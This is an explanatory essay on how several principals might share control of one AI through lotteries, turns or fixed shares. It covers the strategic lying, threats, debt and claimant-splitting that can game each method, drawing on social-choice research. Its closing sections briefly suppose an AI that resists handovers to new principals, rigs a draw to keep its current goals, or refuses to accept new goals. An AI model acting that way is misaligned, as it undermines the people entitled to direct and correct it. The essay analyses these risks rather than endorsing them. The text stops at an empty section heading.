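The choice between those lotteries can matter a great deal to allies. According to *Sampford Apportionment Satisfies Threshold Monotonicity* (Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026), two lotteries can give every party the same individual chances but give a coalition very different chances of winning a majority. Suppose W, X, Y and Z have equal weights and are sharing two years of control. One lottery uses a coin toss to give both years either to W and X or to Y and Z. The other picks one winner from each pair. In either lottery, every principal has a 50 per cent chance of getting a year. But if W and X are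 allies, they have a 50 per cent chance of controlling both years in the first lottery and no chance in the second.

Aziz and his two co-authors prove that Sampford sampling, a random method of allotting seats, avoids one kind of unfairness to coalitions. If every member of a coalition becomes entitled to more seats and no outsider does, the coalition's chance of reaching any given number of seats never falls. The method also gives each party an expected number of seats equal to its entitlement, and the actual number is always that entitlement rounded up or down to a whole number.

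Waldspurger devised a similar compromise for computers, the multi-winner lottery. It picks one winning ticket at random, then takes the others at equal intervals through the list. With 100 tickets and four winners, the winning tickets are 25 apart, so A's 50 tickets always win two turns. B's 30 win one turn and have a 20 per cent chance of a second, while C's 20 have an 80 per cent chance of one. With ten winners, A, B and C always get five, three and two turns. In simulations of two programs with a 7:3 split, choosing four winners at a time halved the average error and cut the smaller program's longest wait from 49 slices to 7. But with a 13:1 split the error fell by only about 10 per cent, because four winners are too few to guarantee the smaller program a turn.

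Draws can also be linked over time. *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins* (Gölz, Peters and Procaccia, 2022) discusses a proposal to cut the European Commission to 15 members and choose which of the 27 member states send one by a weighted lottery every five years. A simulation by its proposers and others found that it would take 30 lotteries, or 150 years, to reach a 99 per cent chance that every state had sent a commissioner. The paper's method, cumulative rounding, gives each state exactly its assigned chance in every lottery, but links the lotteries so that a state's running total of commissioners always equals the total it is due, rounded up or down. Every state would then be sure to send a commissioner within 55 years.

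For A, B and C, cumulative rounding would also settle who goes first. B would have a 30 per cent chance of controlling the AI in each year, including the first, and would still control it for exactly three years of the decade. B's expected share of the total value would be 30 per cent however much more the early years are worth than the late ones, so the principals wouldn't have to agree on a discount rate.

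*The Census and the Second Law* (2017) objects to lotteries for seats on the grounds that an apportionment must be as good as possible in the actual case, not on average over an imagined series of draws. This objection is strong against independent draws, which can leave C with more years than A, but much weaker against linked draws, whose results are always close to the weights. The paper does accept that chance is the only fair way to divide an odd number of seats among an even number of equally populous states, unless the size of the legislature can change.

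### From draws to turns, and from turns to shares

As draws become more frequent, a lottery approaches time-sharing. With daily draws, the standard deviation of B's total over the decade is less than 8 units, under 3 per cent of the expected total.

Time-sharing approaches resource partition as turns become shorter. Stoica and colleagues compare their scheduler with an ideal system that in effect partitions the processor, running every program continuously at a rate proportional to its weight. They tested the scheduler on a PC with three programs, weights of 3, 2 and 1, and slices of 10 milliseconds. Each program's processor time stayed within one slice of the ideal. If A, B and C took turns of one day under the same rule, none would ever be more than a day's output, about 0.27 units, from its share under partition.

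Stoica and colleagues say slices can't shrink forever because switching between programs takes time and some operations have to finish once they have started. Suppose each handover of the AI uses a tenth of a unit. Over ten years, the stride schedule would then lose about 11 units with monthly turns and about 328 with daily turns, nearly a third of the AI's total capacity. Some tasks also need all of the AI's capacity at once. B can run such a task during its turn, however short, but never with a permanent 30 per cent share.

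### When averaging fails

More lottery draws bring the results closer to the weights only if the decisions are small, independent and reversible. When decisions differ in importance, the variance of B's result is 0.21 times the sum of the squared stakes. Because the stakes are squared, the largest decisions account for most of that variance.

In the earlier case, one decision is worth 70 points and ten are worth 3 points each. If the principals hold a separate draw for every decision, B expects 30 points with a standard deviation of 32. With eleven equally important decisions and the same total, the standard deviation would be only 14. Splitting the ten small decisions into a thousand tiny ones would barely reduce the spread, because almost all of it comes from the draw for the large one.

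Links between decisions can make one draw dominate the result. Suppose the winner of the first year's draw signs contracts that commit half of the AI's resources in every later year to its own project. The first draw determines the use of 550 of the 1,000 units, and B's standard deviation rises from 145 to 261. The standard deviation would stay above 250 even if the principals held a million draws for the remaining resources.

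A temporary advantage distorts the results less. If each year's winner had an even chance of staying on for another year without a draw, B's standard deviation over the decade would be 234 units and its chance of getting nothing would be 16 per cent. But the advantage fades within a few years, so the results would still come close to the weights over a long enough period.

When decisions are irreversible, extra draws make the outcome less proportional. If draws were monthly instead of yearly, C would have a 93 per cent chance of flooding the disputed valley within the first year. Averaging works because a principal can make up for losing one draw by winning another, but A and B couldn't reverse the flooding by winning later draws.

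### When the spread matters to a principal

A principal whose value rises in proportion to its resources is indifferent to the spread, but one with diminishing returns prefers less spread. Suppose B's value is the square root of its share of the decade's resources, so full control is worth 1. Partition and fixed turns are each worth √0.3, or about 0.55, to B, while the single lottery is worth only 0.30. Ten yearly draws are worth 0.53, so B recovers nearly all of the difference without a guaranteed share.

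That only works if B can spread its resources over time. If B can't save anything for later and returns diminish within each year, time-sharing and lotteries come close to partition only when control changes hands many times a year.

Other principals need a large spread of possible results. Suppose B has a project that requires 60 per cent of all the resources over the ten years and is worthless with less. Partition and fixed turns give B 300 of the 600 units it needs, so the project fails. The single lottery gives it a 30 per cent chance of success. With ten yearly draws, B would have to win at least six, a 4.7 per cent chance, and with monthly draws it has practically no chance. If A and C had projects of the same size, all three would fail under partition, but one would be certain to succeed under the single lottery.

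B may be able to do better still by gambling with its own resources. If A's value rises in proportion to its resources, A loses nothing in expectation by staking 300 units against B's 300 on a coin toss. The toss gives B a 50 per cent chance of reaching 600 units, compared with 30 per cent in the lottery, and B could offer A slightly better odds to make the bet attractive. Partition can therefore suit a principal that wants to gamble, as long as someone will accept the bet. A cautious principal in a lottery can likewise trade its chance for a guaranteed share, but only before the draw.

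### More powerholders, less spread

The same mathematics applies to how many people hold power after a period of rapid AI progress. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) treats these powerholders roughly as random draws from humanity. Most are "easygoers", content with a good civilisation in the Milky Way. A few are "bodhisattvas", who are committed to the correct moral values and want to use distant galaxies to promote them, and a few are "rivals", who want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes. Bodhisattvas and rivals divide these galaxies in proportion to their numbers, and the value of the future equals the bodhisattvas' share.

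Let p be the proportion of people who are bodhisattvas and q the proportion who are rivals. If a group of N powerholders includes at least one person of either kind, the bodhisattvas' expected share is p/(p + q). Otherwise it is zero. The expected value of the future is therefore

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

Adding powerholders to a small group raises the expected value and reduces the variance. When N is large, the bracket is close to 1, so adding people only reduces the variance. In Forethought's example, one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The expected value is about 0.09 with 1,000 powerholders, 0.43 with 10,000 and 0.50 with 100,000. Going from 100,000 to a million leaves it at 0.50 but cuts the standard deviation from about 11.5 percentage points to 3.5.

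This assumes that twice the resources are worth twice as much by the correct values. Forethought thinks diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for having many powerholders. That is consistent with B preferring a smaller spread when the value B gets grows with the square root of its share.

The result changes if one person can ruin everything. Forethought also considers "destroyers", people who would wipe out all the value if they could. Each added powerholder might be a destroyer, and one is enough to reduce the total value to zero, just as one winning draw is enough for C to flood the valley. Given Forethought's guesses about how rare destroyers are, adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000 and does harm after that. Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely that one person could do so much damage.

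For its figures, Forethought also assumes that powerholders differ as much as two randomly chosen people do. Members of a small group that seized power together would probably be much more alike, so adding another from the same background would reduce the spread far less.

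## How each method can be gamed

The results so far assume that principals report their aims honestly and follow the rules. But a principal can often do better by lying about its aims, misusing its share of control or inflating its weight.

### Lying about what one likes

When a rule uses principals' reports to choose a mixture, a principal can gain by lying, whether the mixture divides money, time or probability. If A, B and C each like only their own project, none of them gains by pretending otherwise. But when principals like some of the same outcomes, each can try to leave the others to spend their shares on those outcomes.

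Aziz and colleagues compare three rules in *Fair mixing*:

- The egalitarian rule raises the lowest utility as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.
- The conditional utilitarian rule gives each voter an equal part of the mixture. Each part goes to the outcome with the most supporters among those the voter likes, or is split evenly if several tie.
- The Nash product rule picks the mixture with the highest product of utilities.

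Suppose voter 1 likes outcomes a and b, voter 2 likes only b, and voter 3 likes only c. If all three are honest, the egalitarian rule chooses half b and half c, so everyone has a utility of 1/2. If voter 1 claims to like only a, each voter appears to like a different outcome, so each outcome gets a third. Voter 1 still likes b as well, so voter 1's true utility rises to 2/3, while the other two drop to 1/3.

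Under the conditional utilitarian rule, voter 1 gains nothing from the same lie. With honest reports, voter 1's and voter 2's parts both go to b, and voter 1 has a utility of 2/3. The lie moves voter 1's third from b to a, which leaves voter 1's utility at 2/3 and lowers voter 2's by 1/3. The Nash product rule gives the same results in this example.

Aziz and colleagues prove that the conditional utilitarian rule is strategyproof in every case. A voter's own part already goes entirely to outcomes that voter likes, so lying can't improve it. Pretending to dislike one of those outcomes can only drive other voters' parts away from it, and pretending to like another can only draw their parts to an outcome the voter dislikes.

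### What a strategyproof rule wastes

The conditional utilitarian rule is a refined random dictatorship, and it can also miss improvements that would hurt nobody. Suppose five viewers vote on a television channel's airtime:

- viewer 1 likes only news;
- viewer 2 likes news and films;
- viewer 3 likes news and music;
- viewer 4 likes sport and films;
- viewer 5 likes sport and music.

The rule gives 60 per cent to news, 20 to sport, and 10 each to films and music. If the channel moved the films' share to news and the music's share to sport, viewer 1 would gain 10 percentage points and nobody would lose. Random priority, which uses a random order of voters, wastes more. It gives films and music about 17 per cent each, so viewer 1 would gain about 17 points from the same change.

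Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005) proved in *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences* that any efficient rule that guarantees every voter an individual fair share is not strategyproof, so a voter can sometimes gain by lying. A rule is efficient if no other mixture would help one voter without hurting another. The theorem covers rules that treat all voters alike and all outcomes alike, when there are at least five voters and 17 outcomes.

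Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, give a short proof that needs only four outcomes. It replaces fair share with the much weaker demand that every voter get a utility above zero. In terms of the television example, it goes like this:

1. Suppose viewer 5 really likes news and sport, and says so. Swapping sport and films would now leave the same set of ballots, so a rule that treats outcomes alike must give them equal shares. Viewer 4 likes only those two, so both shares are above zero. Since films get some airtime, viewer 5 has a utility below 1.
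2. Now suppose viewer 5 claims to like sport and music instead. The ballots are then the ones listed above, in which films and music are interchangeable and must get equal shares. If those shares were above zero, the channel could help viewer 1 at no cost to anyone. An efficient rule therefore gives both of them nothing.
3. All the airtime then goes to news and sport, which is everything viewer 5 likes. The lie has raised viewer 5's utility to 1.

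The table shows the liar's true utility in both examples.

| Rule | Voter 1, honest | Voter 1, lying | Viewer 5, honest | Viewer 5, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 50% | 67% | 75% | 100% |
| Conditional utilitarian | 67% | 67% | 90% | 80% |
| Nash product | 67% | 67% | 87% | 100% |

Bogomolnaia and her co-authors suspected that a stronger theorem was true, and Brandl and colleagues proved it. They expressed the question as a logic problem, and a computer found a proof that runs through 386 sets of ballots. The theorem shows that with at least six voters and four outcomes, no rule can be efficient and strategyproof and also give every voter something, even if the rule may favour some voters or outcomes over others.

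Duddy (2015) shows in *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences* that efficiency, strategyproofness and a group version of fair share are compatible if there are at most four voters or at most three outcomes. For three principals such as A, B and C, the conditional utilitarian rule is therefore efficient. This also holds with unequal weights, because a bloc of 30 identical voters gains or loses together.

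This holds only if principals simply like or dislike each outcome. Gibbard's theorem still applies when preferences come in degrees, as they did when A, B and C rated the joint project described earlier at 60, 50 and 40 per cent of the value of full control.

For larger groups, Aziz and colleagues give a formula for the most that the conditional utilitarian rule can waste. With ten voters, no other mixture could raise everyone's utility by more than 18 per cent. With 100 voters the limit is about 93 per cent, which is a weak guarantee, but the average loss in their simulations of small groups was much lower.

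### How much a lie can gain

A rule that isn't strategyproof may still be good enough if voters gain little by lying. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, measure this gain with the incentive ratio, the largest factor by which lying can multiply a voter's utility. The ratio grows in proportion to the number of outcomes for the egalitarian rule, but for the Nash product rule it is 2 regardless of the number of voters or outcomes.

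The proof divides each voter's utility after the lie by their utility before it. Because the honest mixture has the highest possible product of utilities, these ratios add up to at most n for n voters. Aziz and his two co-authors show that the ratios of the n − 1 honest voters always add up to more than n − 2, so the liar's ratio must be less than 2. Similarly, no group can lie in a way that more than doubles every member's utility.

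No rule that meets the same fairness condition as the Nash product rule can have a lower ratio. Under that condition, if all members of a group like some common outcome, their average utility must be at least the group's fraction of the electorate.

In simulations with 100 voters and ten outcomes, every set of ballots contained some voter who could gain by lying under the Nash product rule, but the most profitable lie raised the liar's utility by only 11 to 18 per cent on average. Under the egalitarian rule the average gain was about 74 per cent, mostly because voters could do what voter 1 did and name only the outcomes that would otherwise get nothing.

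Aziz and colleagues add that finding a good lie takes effort, since the liar has to learn how others will vote and then work out the best response. That effort may deter citizens voting on a park, but it is less likely to deter companies dividing up an AI, because the companies have more at stake and can pay for the computation.

The Nash product rule has another weakness that supporters of a project could exploit. In a nine-voter example from Brandl and colleagues, a project's share falls from 66.7 to 65.8 per cent when one more voter approves it, so its supporters would do better if that voter withheld approval.

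The egalitarian rule is much harder to game when an organiser can exclude people from outcomes they claim to dislike. Voter 1 would then lose access to b and get only 1/3 by lying, compared with 1/2 by being honest. Aziz and colleagues prove in *Fair mixing* that with such exclusion, lying never pays under the egalitarian rule, though it sometimes still pays under the Nash product rule. An organiser could withhold the results of a joint research project from a company that refused to back it, but could not exclude a principal from the benefits of a cooler climate.

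Whether voters can gain by lying also depends on how they judge a budget. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) studies voters who each report an ideal split between several projects. If voters add up the gaps between the actual and ideal shares, the same conflict between efficiency, strategyproofness and proportionality returns. The conflict disappears if each voter cares only about the project that gets the smallest fraction of its ideal share. A voter whose ideal is 10, 40 and 50 per cent would then rate a split of 5, 45 and 50 at one half, because the first project gets half its ideal share. For such voters, the Nash product rule is efficient and fair, and neither individuals nor groups can gain by lying.

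### Threats under resource partition

Principals who own separate shares can spend them without reporting anything, but they can also use them against each other. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Bob will probably think the world would be better without Alice, whether or not he gives in.

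A principal can gain a lot from a threat if it can do a lot of harm with few resources. Suppose A gets 50 units of value and C gets 20 if A leaves C alone, but A can spend resources on something that does A no good and reduces C's value by five units for every unit spent. If A threatens to spend 4 units this way, the fallback is 46 for A and 0 for C. Under the Nash bargaining solution, C then gives A 8 units a year, and they end up with 58 and 12. If A threatens to spend 10 units, C hands over all 20. A doesn't have to spend anything in either case.

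In the deals described earlier, C also gave A something in return for changing its plans, but A had wanted to carry out its project anyway. A threat is a plan that A would drop if C had nothing to offer. The distinction is clear in principle but hard to enforce, because A can always claim to like the harmful project for its own sake.

If C refuses A's demand, A may carry out the threat to make later ones believable. Forethought warns that carrying out threats could destroy much of the value of the future even if groups spend only a small fraction of their resources on it, because on many moral views bad things count for more than good ones. It also thinks that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Laws against threats might help, but Forethought isn't sure that groups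 with different values would agree to them or keep them.

One partial defence is to set the fallback in a bargain at what each principal would do if the others didn't exist. A would then gain nothing from its threat. Someone uncertain between moral theories can stipulate this fallback, since the theories' representatives are imaginary. With real principals, someone has to judge what A would have done without C, and stop A from doing anything worse.

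### Cancelling and free-riding

In Procreation, the two theories' spending cancelled out because each really did oppose the other's cause. A principal can also fund opposition to a project it hardly minds, hoping someone will pay it to stop.

Bargainers can also gain by understating the value of a compromise. The Nash bargaining solution stays the same if a bargainer multiplies all its scores by ten, but it depends on the ratios between those scores. In Procreation, malaria nets were worth 3 to each side. If the anti-natalists' bargainer claimed the nets were worth only 1, about 6 per cent of the money would move to contraception, and the anti-natalists' true score would rise from 3 to 3.4.

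Partition also tempts principals to leave shared goods to others. Suppose each unit spent on protecting the AI from hackers is worth 0.6 units to every principal, while a unit spent on a principal's own project is worth 1 to that principal alone. If all three spend everything on their own projects, A gets 50, B gets 30 and C gets 20. If they all spend everything on security, each gets 60. But if C alone goes back to its own project, it gets 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. A then gets only 48, less than the 50 it would get if nobody contributed to security, so A has good reason to stop as well.

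A binding contract could solve this if everyone admits to valuing security. But C can claim not to care about hackers and ask to be left out of the contract, which is the same kind of lie as voter 1's. Partition therefore avoids misreporting only while the principals have no shared needs to contribute to.

A majority can also make a small share less valuable by changing the rules that apply to everyone. Forethought points out that under majority rule, most people could ban activities that they don't especially value but a minority values highly. C would still own 20 units a year but might have nothing worthwhile to spend them on.

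### Spending the next principal's turn

Under time-sharing, a principal can use its turn to limit what its successor can do. In the valley-flooding example, C wanted the irreversible result for its own sake. But a principal may also choose an irreversible option only because its successor would undo anything else. For example, it might sign a long contract with heavy cancellation fees even though a short one would be cheaper.

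Debt has the same effect. Suppose A controls the AI this year and can borrow from next year's 100 units without interest. The value of a project grows with the square root of the units spent on it in each year, and A cares only about its own project. If A is certain to be in charge next year as well, it borrows nothing. With a 50 per cent chance of being in charge, it borrows 60 units, and with no chance it borrows all 100. If A values its successor's project half as much as its own, it borrows only 28 units at a 50 per cent chance.

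In *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (1990), Alesina and Tabellini found this pattern in a model of two parties that want to spend public money on different things. Elections decide at random who governs next. The governing party borrows more than it would if it were sure of staying in office, because a rival may be in power when the debt has to be repaid. Borrowing rises as the parties' aims move further apart and as the government's chance of re-election falls. Yearly draws for control of an AI would create the same incentive, and principals with small weights would have the most reason to borrow when they won.

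*Why a Stubborn Conservative Would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989) models a government that knows who will replace it, as a principal does under a fixed schedule. In the model, a conservative government wants low public spending and expects a successor that wants more. By leaving debts, it can make high spending too costly for the successor. Spending ends up between the levels the two governments would choose if each could stay in power. If the conservative government is stubborn enough about its preferred level, it borrows more than it would if it were staying.

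Both models leave out reputation and legal limits on debt, so they show an incentive to borrow but don't predict how much a given principal will borrow. The simplest safeguard is to forbid each principal to spend more than its own turn's resources. Another is to count borrowing as use of the AI. If a program overruns its turn, Waldspurger and Weihl's scheduler already makes it wait longer for the next one. A principal that borrowed half of next year's units could likewise be made to wait an extra half turn.

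A principal could try to escape the extra wait by leaving and returning as a newcomer. Waldspurger and Weihl prevent this by recording how much of its wait a program has left when it leaves, and adding that to its wait when it returns. This works only if the scheduler recognises the program, and it cannot deter a principal on its final turn, because that principal has no later turn to lose.

### Refusing to hand over

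The most direct way to cheat at time-sharing is to stay in control after one's turn ends. Rotation agreements between politicians have had very different results.

In April 2020, Benjamin Netanyahu and Benny Gantz agreed to share a three-year term as prime minister of Israel, with Netanyahu serving the first 18 months and Gantz taking over in November 2021. Parliament wrote the arrangement into one of the country's Basic Laws. Under the coalition deal, Gantz would become caretaker prime minister if Netanyahu's side brought the government down early, unless it fell because parliament failed to pass a budget. Netanyahu then insisted on a one-year budget, although the agreement called for a two-year one. No budget passed, so parliament dissolved automatically in December 2020, and Gantz never became prime minister. Each side blamed the other for the government's collapse.

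Ireland's two largest governing parties made a similar agreement in June 2020. Micheál Martin of Fianna Fáil became Taoiseach, or prime minister, and handed over to Leo Varadkar of Fine Gael in December 2022. No special law forced Martin to resign, but the parties had similar numbers of seats and needed each other's votes to govern. An early election would also have been risky for both because Sinn Féin led the polls. Martin stayed in government as deputy prime minister. After the 2024 election, the same two parties agreed to rotate again.

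These two cases suggest that a detailed legal guarantee may matter less than whether the first leader loses something by breaking the agreement, though two cases are too few to show what makes rotation work in general. Martin's party would have lost its partner in government, while the budget exception let Netanyahu remain in office as caretaker until the following June.

The order of turns affects how much a principal has to lose by refusing to hand over control. If A takes all five of its years first, it has no turns left when B's turn comes, so B and C can't punish it by withholding later ones. If turns alternate in the stride order, A gives up control after year one with four turns still to come, which it would put at risk by seizing year two. But A takes its last turn in year eight, before the final turns of B and C, and after that it has no selfish reason to hand over. Whatever the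 order, the principal in control just before the final turn has a reason to stay on. Alternation reduces the temptation to refuse, but someone still has to enforce the final handovers. If the AI carries out the handovers itself, the principals must also be sure that it will accept new goals when the turn changes.

### Rigging a draw

Cheating in a lottery leaves little evidence. Anyone can check a partition by counting units, but if C wins a single lottery, nobody can tell from the result whether the draw was fair, because C had a 20 per cent chance of winning honestly. Even repeated wins are not proof, since C would win five or more of ten honest yearly draws about 3 per cent of the time. A little tampering can also change the odds considerably. If B could secretly discard one unfavourable result and draw again, its chance of winning would rise from 30 to 51 per cent.

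The principals therefore have to protect the procedure itself. One way to do this needs no trusted organiser. Each principal secretly picks a number from 0 to 99 and seals it in an envelope. Once all the envelopes are on the table, they open them, add up the numbers and keep the last two digits. A wins on 0 to 49, B on 50 to 79 and C on 80 to 99. If the numbers are 37, 85 and 64, the sum is 186, so the result is 86 and C wins.

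As long as at least one principal picked a number at random and nobody else knew it, all hundred results are equally likely. B can therefore make the draw fair by choosing its own number at random, even if A and C conspire. However, whoever opens last can work out the result first and refuse to continue, so the rules should count a refusal as a loss.

### Acting before the draw

Whoever runs the AI before the draw can also make the result matter less. Suppose A runs it for the few weeks before and signs contracts that commit half of the decade's resources to its own project. A then has 500 units for certain and a 50 per cent chance of the other 500, so its expected total rises from 500 to 750. B's falls to 150 and C's to 100, even though the draw itself is fair. To prevent this, the principals have to freeze major commitments until they know the winner.

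Threats before a draw can be worse than threats under partition. Under partition, C's 20 units a year limit the harm it can do, but if it wins the lottery it controls everything. Suppose C threatens to destroy something A values at 100 units if it wins. C has a 20 per cent chance of winning, so A's expected loss from the threat is 20 units. A would give up as much as two percentage points of its own chance of winning, worth 20 units over the decade, to make C withdraw the threat.

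Newberry and Ord's parliament has the same weakness, because a minority could propose something terrible that it doesn't want and then demand votes in return for dropping it. The decision-maker can rule this out if the delegates are imaginary, as with threats under partition, but real delegates would have to police each other.

After the draw, the losers have no resources left, so the winner gains little by threatening them. The danger is that the losers will refuse to accept the result. A principal that loses a single lottery has no later turn to protect, so it has even less reason to cooperate than a partner in a rotation agreement.

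### Multiplying claimants

A principal can game resource partition, time-sharing and lotteries by inflating its own weight, because all three methods apply whatever weights they are given. If each company that shares an AI gets an equal weight, one of three companies could split into four and raise its share from a third to two-thirds.

Waldspurger and Weihl faced the same danger in computers. Programs that trust each other benefit from issuing themselves more tickets when they need more processor time, but any program could then take over the processor by issuing a huge number. They therefore give each trusting group its own currency, backed by a fixed number of basic tickets. If B's currency is backed by 30 basic tickets and B issues 300 tickets to its teams, each is worth a tenth of a basic ticket; if B issues 3,000, each is worth a hundredth. Issuing more tickets changes how B's teams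 share their 30 per cent but does not affect A or C.

Of the three voting rules, only the egalitarian rule ignores duplicates. Adding a voter with exactly the same tastes as an existing one doesn't change the mixture. Voters therefore gain nothing by bringing in friends with identical tastes, but it also means that 90 voters who agree count no more than one who disagrees with them.

Voters can still game the egalitarian rule by pretending that their preferences differ. Suppose voter 3 splits c into two nearly identical versions and recruits an accomplice. Voter 3 claims to like only the first version, and the accomplice claims to like only the second. The rule then gives a third to b and a third to each version of c, so the two of them get two-thirds of the mixture, up from half.

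The conditional utilitarian and Nash product rules give extra influence to every added voter, even one identical to an existing voter. Any rule that guarantees fair share to groups will reward a group that exaggerates its size, so the organisers must prevent this by means outside the rule. They can check that each voter is a real and separate person, or base the weights on something that people can't create by filling in forms, such as the money each owner paid.

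### Splitting a principal or a theory

If weights depend on money or credence, a principal that splits divides its weight among the parts, so it gains nothing by splitting under resource partition or a lottery. If a principal with 30 per cent of the weight splits into three equal parts, the parts together still own 30 per cent of the resources, or have a 30 per cent chance that one of them wins.

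Time-sharing is less neutral, because splitting or merging can change when principals get their turns. Under the stride schedule, B gets its first turn in year two. If B splits into three principals with a weight of 10 per cent each, their strides are three times as long, and none of them gets a turn until year seven. Small principals can gain by merging. If B and C register as one principal with half the total weight, they control years two, four, six, eight and ten. If they register separately, they get year nine instead of year eight. Drawing the order of turns at random, for example by cumulative rounding, removes this advantage on average.

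Bargaining is the most vulnerable to splitting. Two principals who divide a cake by the ordinary Nash bargaining solution get half each. If one of them splits into two bargainers, the solution maximizes the product of three gains instead of two, so each bargainer gets a third and the side that split gets two-thirds. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's credence-weighted version avoids this, because splitting a credence of one half into two quarters leaves the division at half and half.

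The Moral Marketplace Theory uses the ordinary Nash product, so splitting a theory into several variants, each with its own representative, could increase its bargaining power without increasing its credence. Splitting weakens a theory under My Favorite Theory, so someone who wants to ignore the leading theory can describe it as many variants and follow a rival.

A morally uncertain person can also cheat by adjusting their credences. George, who wants the car, has a motive to become more confident in the common-sense theory. Under partition, each percentage point he adds frees 1 per cent of his savings, so a little wishful thinking has a small effect. Under a weighted sum or an as-if lottery, the same change usually has no effect, but it changes the whole decision if it crosses a threshold.

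### When weights change over time

Some ways of gaining influence are hard to forbid. If weights follow wealth or population, people who save more or have more children gain weight over time, and Forethought thinks this could favour patient and altruistic views. Digital minds would make the problem worse, because a principal that could copy itself might double its numbers in a day. Fixing the weights on a set date prevents this but excludes people who arrive later and have a fair claim.

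A single lottery also gives principals a reason to inflate their weights just before the draw. Suppose C falsely doubles its weight, so that it has 40 tickets out of 120. Its chance of winning rises from 20 to 33 per cent, an expected gain of 133 units over the decade. A permanent partition based on the same false weights would give C the same gain. If the principals recalculated their shares every year and discovered the fraud after the first, C would gain only 13 units.

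## Whether one AI can carry out each method

Even when the principals are honest and agree on the weights, an arrangement works only if the AI carries it out. The standard model of an agent with one consistent set of preferences is the expected-utility maximiser. It gives every outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Such an agent can serve the winner of a single lottery or manage a resource partition, but under time-sharing it has a motive to stop the handovers.

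### Why the AI won't choose to hold a draw

After a single lottery, the AI keeps the winner's goals permanently, so it has no competing goals to reconcile. The difficulty comes before the draw, because an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers to randomise, and is indifferent only when the options tie. The expected utility of a random choice is the average of the options' utilities, which can't exceed the highest of them. If serving A is worth 10 to the AI and serving B is worth 6, a coin toss between them is worth 8.

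Suppose the AI maximises the weighted sum of the principals' shares, with weights of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. Giving A full control scores 0.5, while the proportional draw has an expected score of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so the AI would skip the draw and appoint A. If it weighted all three principals equally, every result would score one third, and it would be as willing to appoint C without a draw as to hold one.

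The principals therefore have to impose the draw from outside. It is safest to hold it before they give the AI any goals, because an AI that already had A's goals would have a reason to rig the draw.

### One objective that produces proportional shares

Resource partition is different, because a single objective can lead an AI to choose it. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the shares of the AI's resources that go to each principal, adding up to one, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the weights. The AI maximises

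w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + … + wₘ log xₘ.

The slope of log x is 1/x, so a small increase in principal i's share raises the total at a rate of wᵢ/xᵢ. If this rate were higher for one principal than for another, moving resources from the second to the first would raise the total. The rate must therefore be the same number k for everyone at the best split, so wᵢ = k·xᵢ. The weights and the shares each add up to one, so k must be 1, and every principal's share equals its weight. This split maximizes the total rather than minimizing it because the slope of log x falls as x grows.

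An equal split between A, B and C gives rates of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, so the AI moves resources towards A until all three rates reach 1. A, B and C then have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the resources, and the value of the objective is −1.03, compared with −1.10 for the equal split and −1.26 for a split of 80, 10 and 10. If A gets everything, the value is minus infinity.

The formula is the logarithm of a weighted Nash product in which every principal's fallback is zero. *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* (Garrabrant, 2022) uses a bet to interpret it in terms of ownership. Someone with $100 can bet at even odds on a coin that they think has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. Betting everything on heads maximises their expected money. Suppose instead that the future self who sees heads owns $60 and the one who sees tails owns $40, and each bets all their money on their own side. The bets partly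 cancel, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads, which also maximises the expected logarithm of money.

An AI with this objective is coherent, because the formula is an ordinary utility function of the final division of resources. But the AI treats every principal as if the value it gets grew with the logarithm of its resources, whether or not that is true. It would therefore refuse any gamble that might leave a principal with nothing, even if B needed 600 units for its project and wanted to stake its 300 on a coin toss.

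The AI could respect the principals' real values by putting those values, instead of the shares, inside the logarithms, but then the split may no longer match the weights. If A's value grows with the square root of its share, and B's and C's values grow in proportion to theirs, A's effective weight is halved and the shares become 33, 40 and 27 per cent. A gets less than its weight because extra resources matter less to it, so it has a reason to hide this.

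If the same formula is applied to chances of control instead of shares of resources, the AI will want a draw with chances of exactly 50, 30 and 20 per cent. But once A has won, the chances are 100, 0 and 0, which again scores minus infinity, so the AI would want to repeat the draw. It would need someone else to make the first result final. An agent that cares about chances in this way is not an expected-utility maximiser. One post in the series *Geometric Rationality*, which promotes logarithmic objectives like this one, states in its title that they break the standard axioms of expected utility.

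An AI with a single objective can also carry out division by subject if the subjects are independent. It can add A's score for energy to B's score for land use, and maximise the total by maximising each score separately. But when one decision affects both subjects, such as where to put a power station, the AI needs an exchange rate between A's scores and B's, and a division of subjects doesn't supply one.

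### One shared AI or three separate ones

The principals could avoid combining their goals by running three AIs, each serving one principal, with 50, 30 and 20 units of resources a year. Each AI would then be coherent for the same reason as the winner's AI after a lottery. A mistake in specifying one AI's goals would also do less damage, at least if the other two could contain it.

The owners would still have to agree on how to protect and repair shared hardware, who may use all 100 units for a job that needs them, how to settle disputes and punish threats, and what to do about anything that affects them all, such as the climate. They would also need a procedure for changing the weights.

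A single AI can handle some of these matters better than separate owners can. In the earlier security example, each unit spent on protection from hackers was worth 0.6 units to every principal, but separate owners were tempted to leave the spending to others. An AI that maximises the weighted logarithms of what the principals receive would spend all 100 units on security, giving each principal 60. If it then moved one unit to A's own project, A would gain 0.4 units and B and C would each lose 0.6. The weighted total would change in proportion to 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6, which is negative. No principal has to sign a contract or trust the others to contribute, although C could still lie about how much it values security.

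Critch and Russell suggest several products that people might share in this way, including office software controlled by a team, household robots controlled by a family, and a security system shared by companies or countries. They worry that if sharing is unattractive, two countries that can't agree on a policy for a joint AI may each build their own, and a race between them would leave less time to make either system safe.

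### An AI whose goals will change

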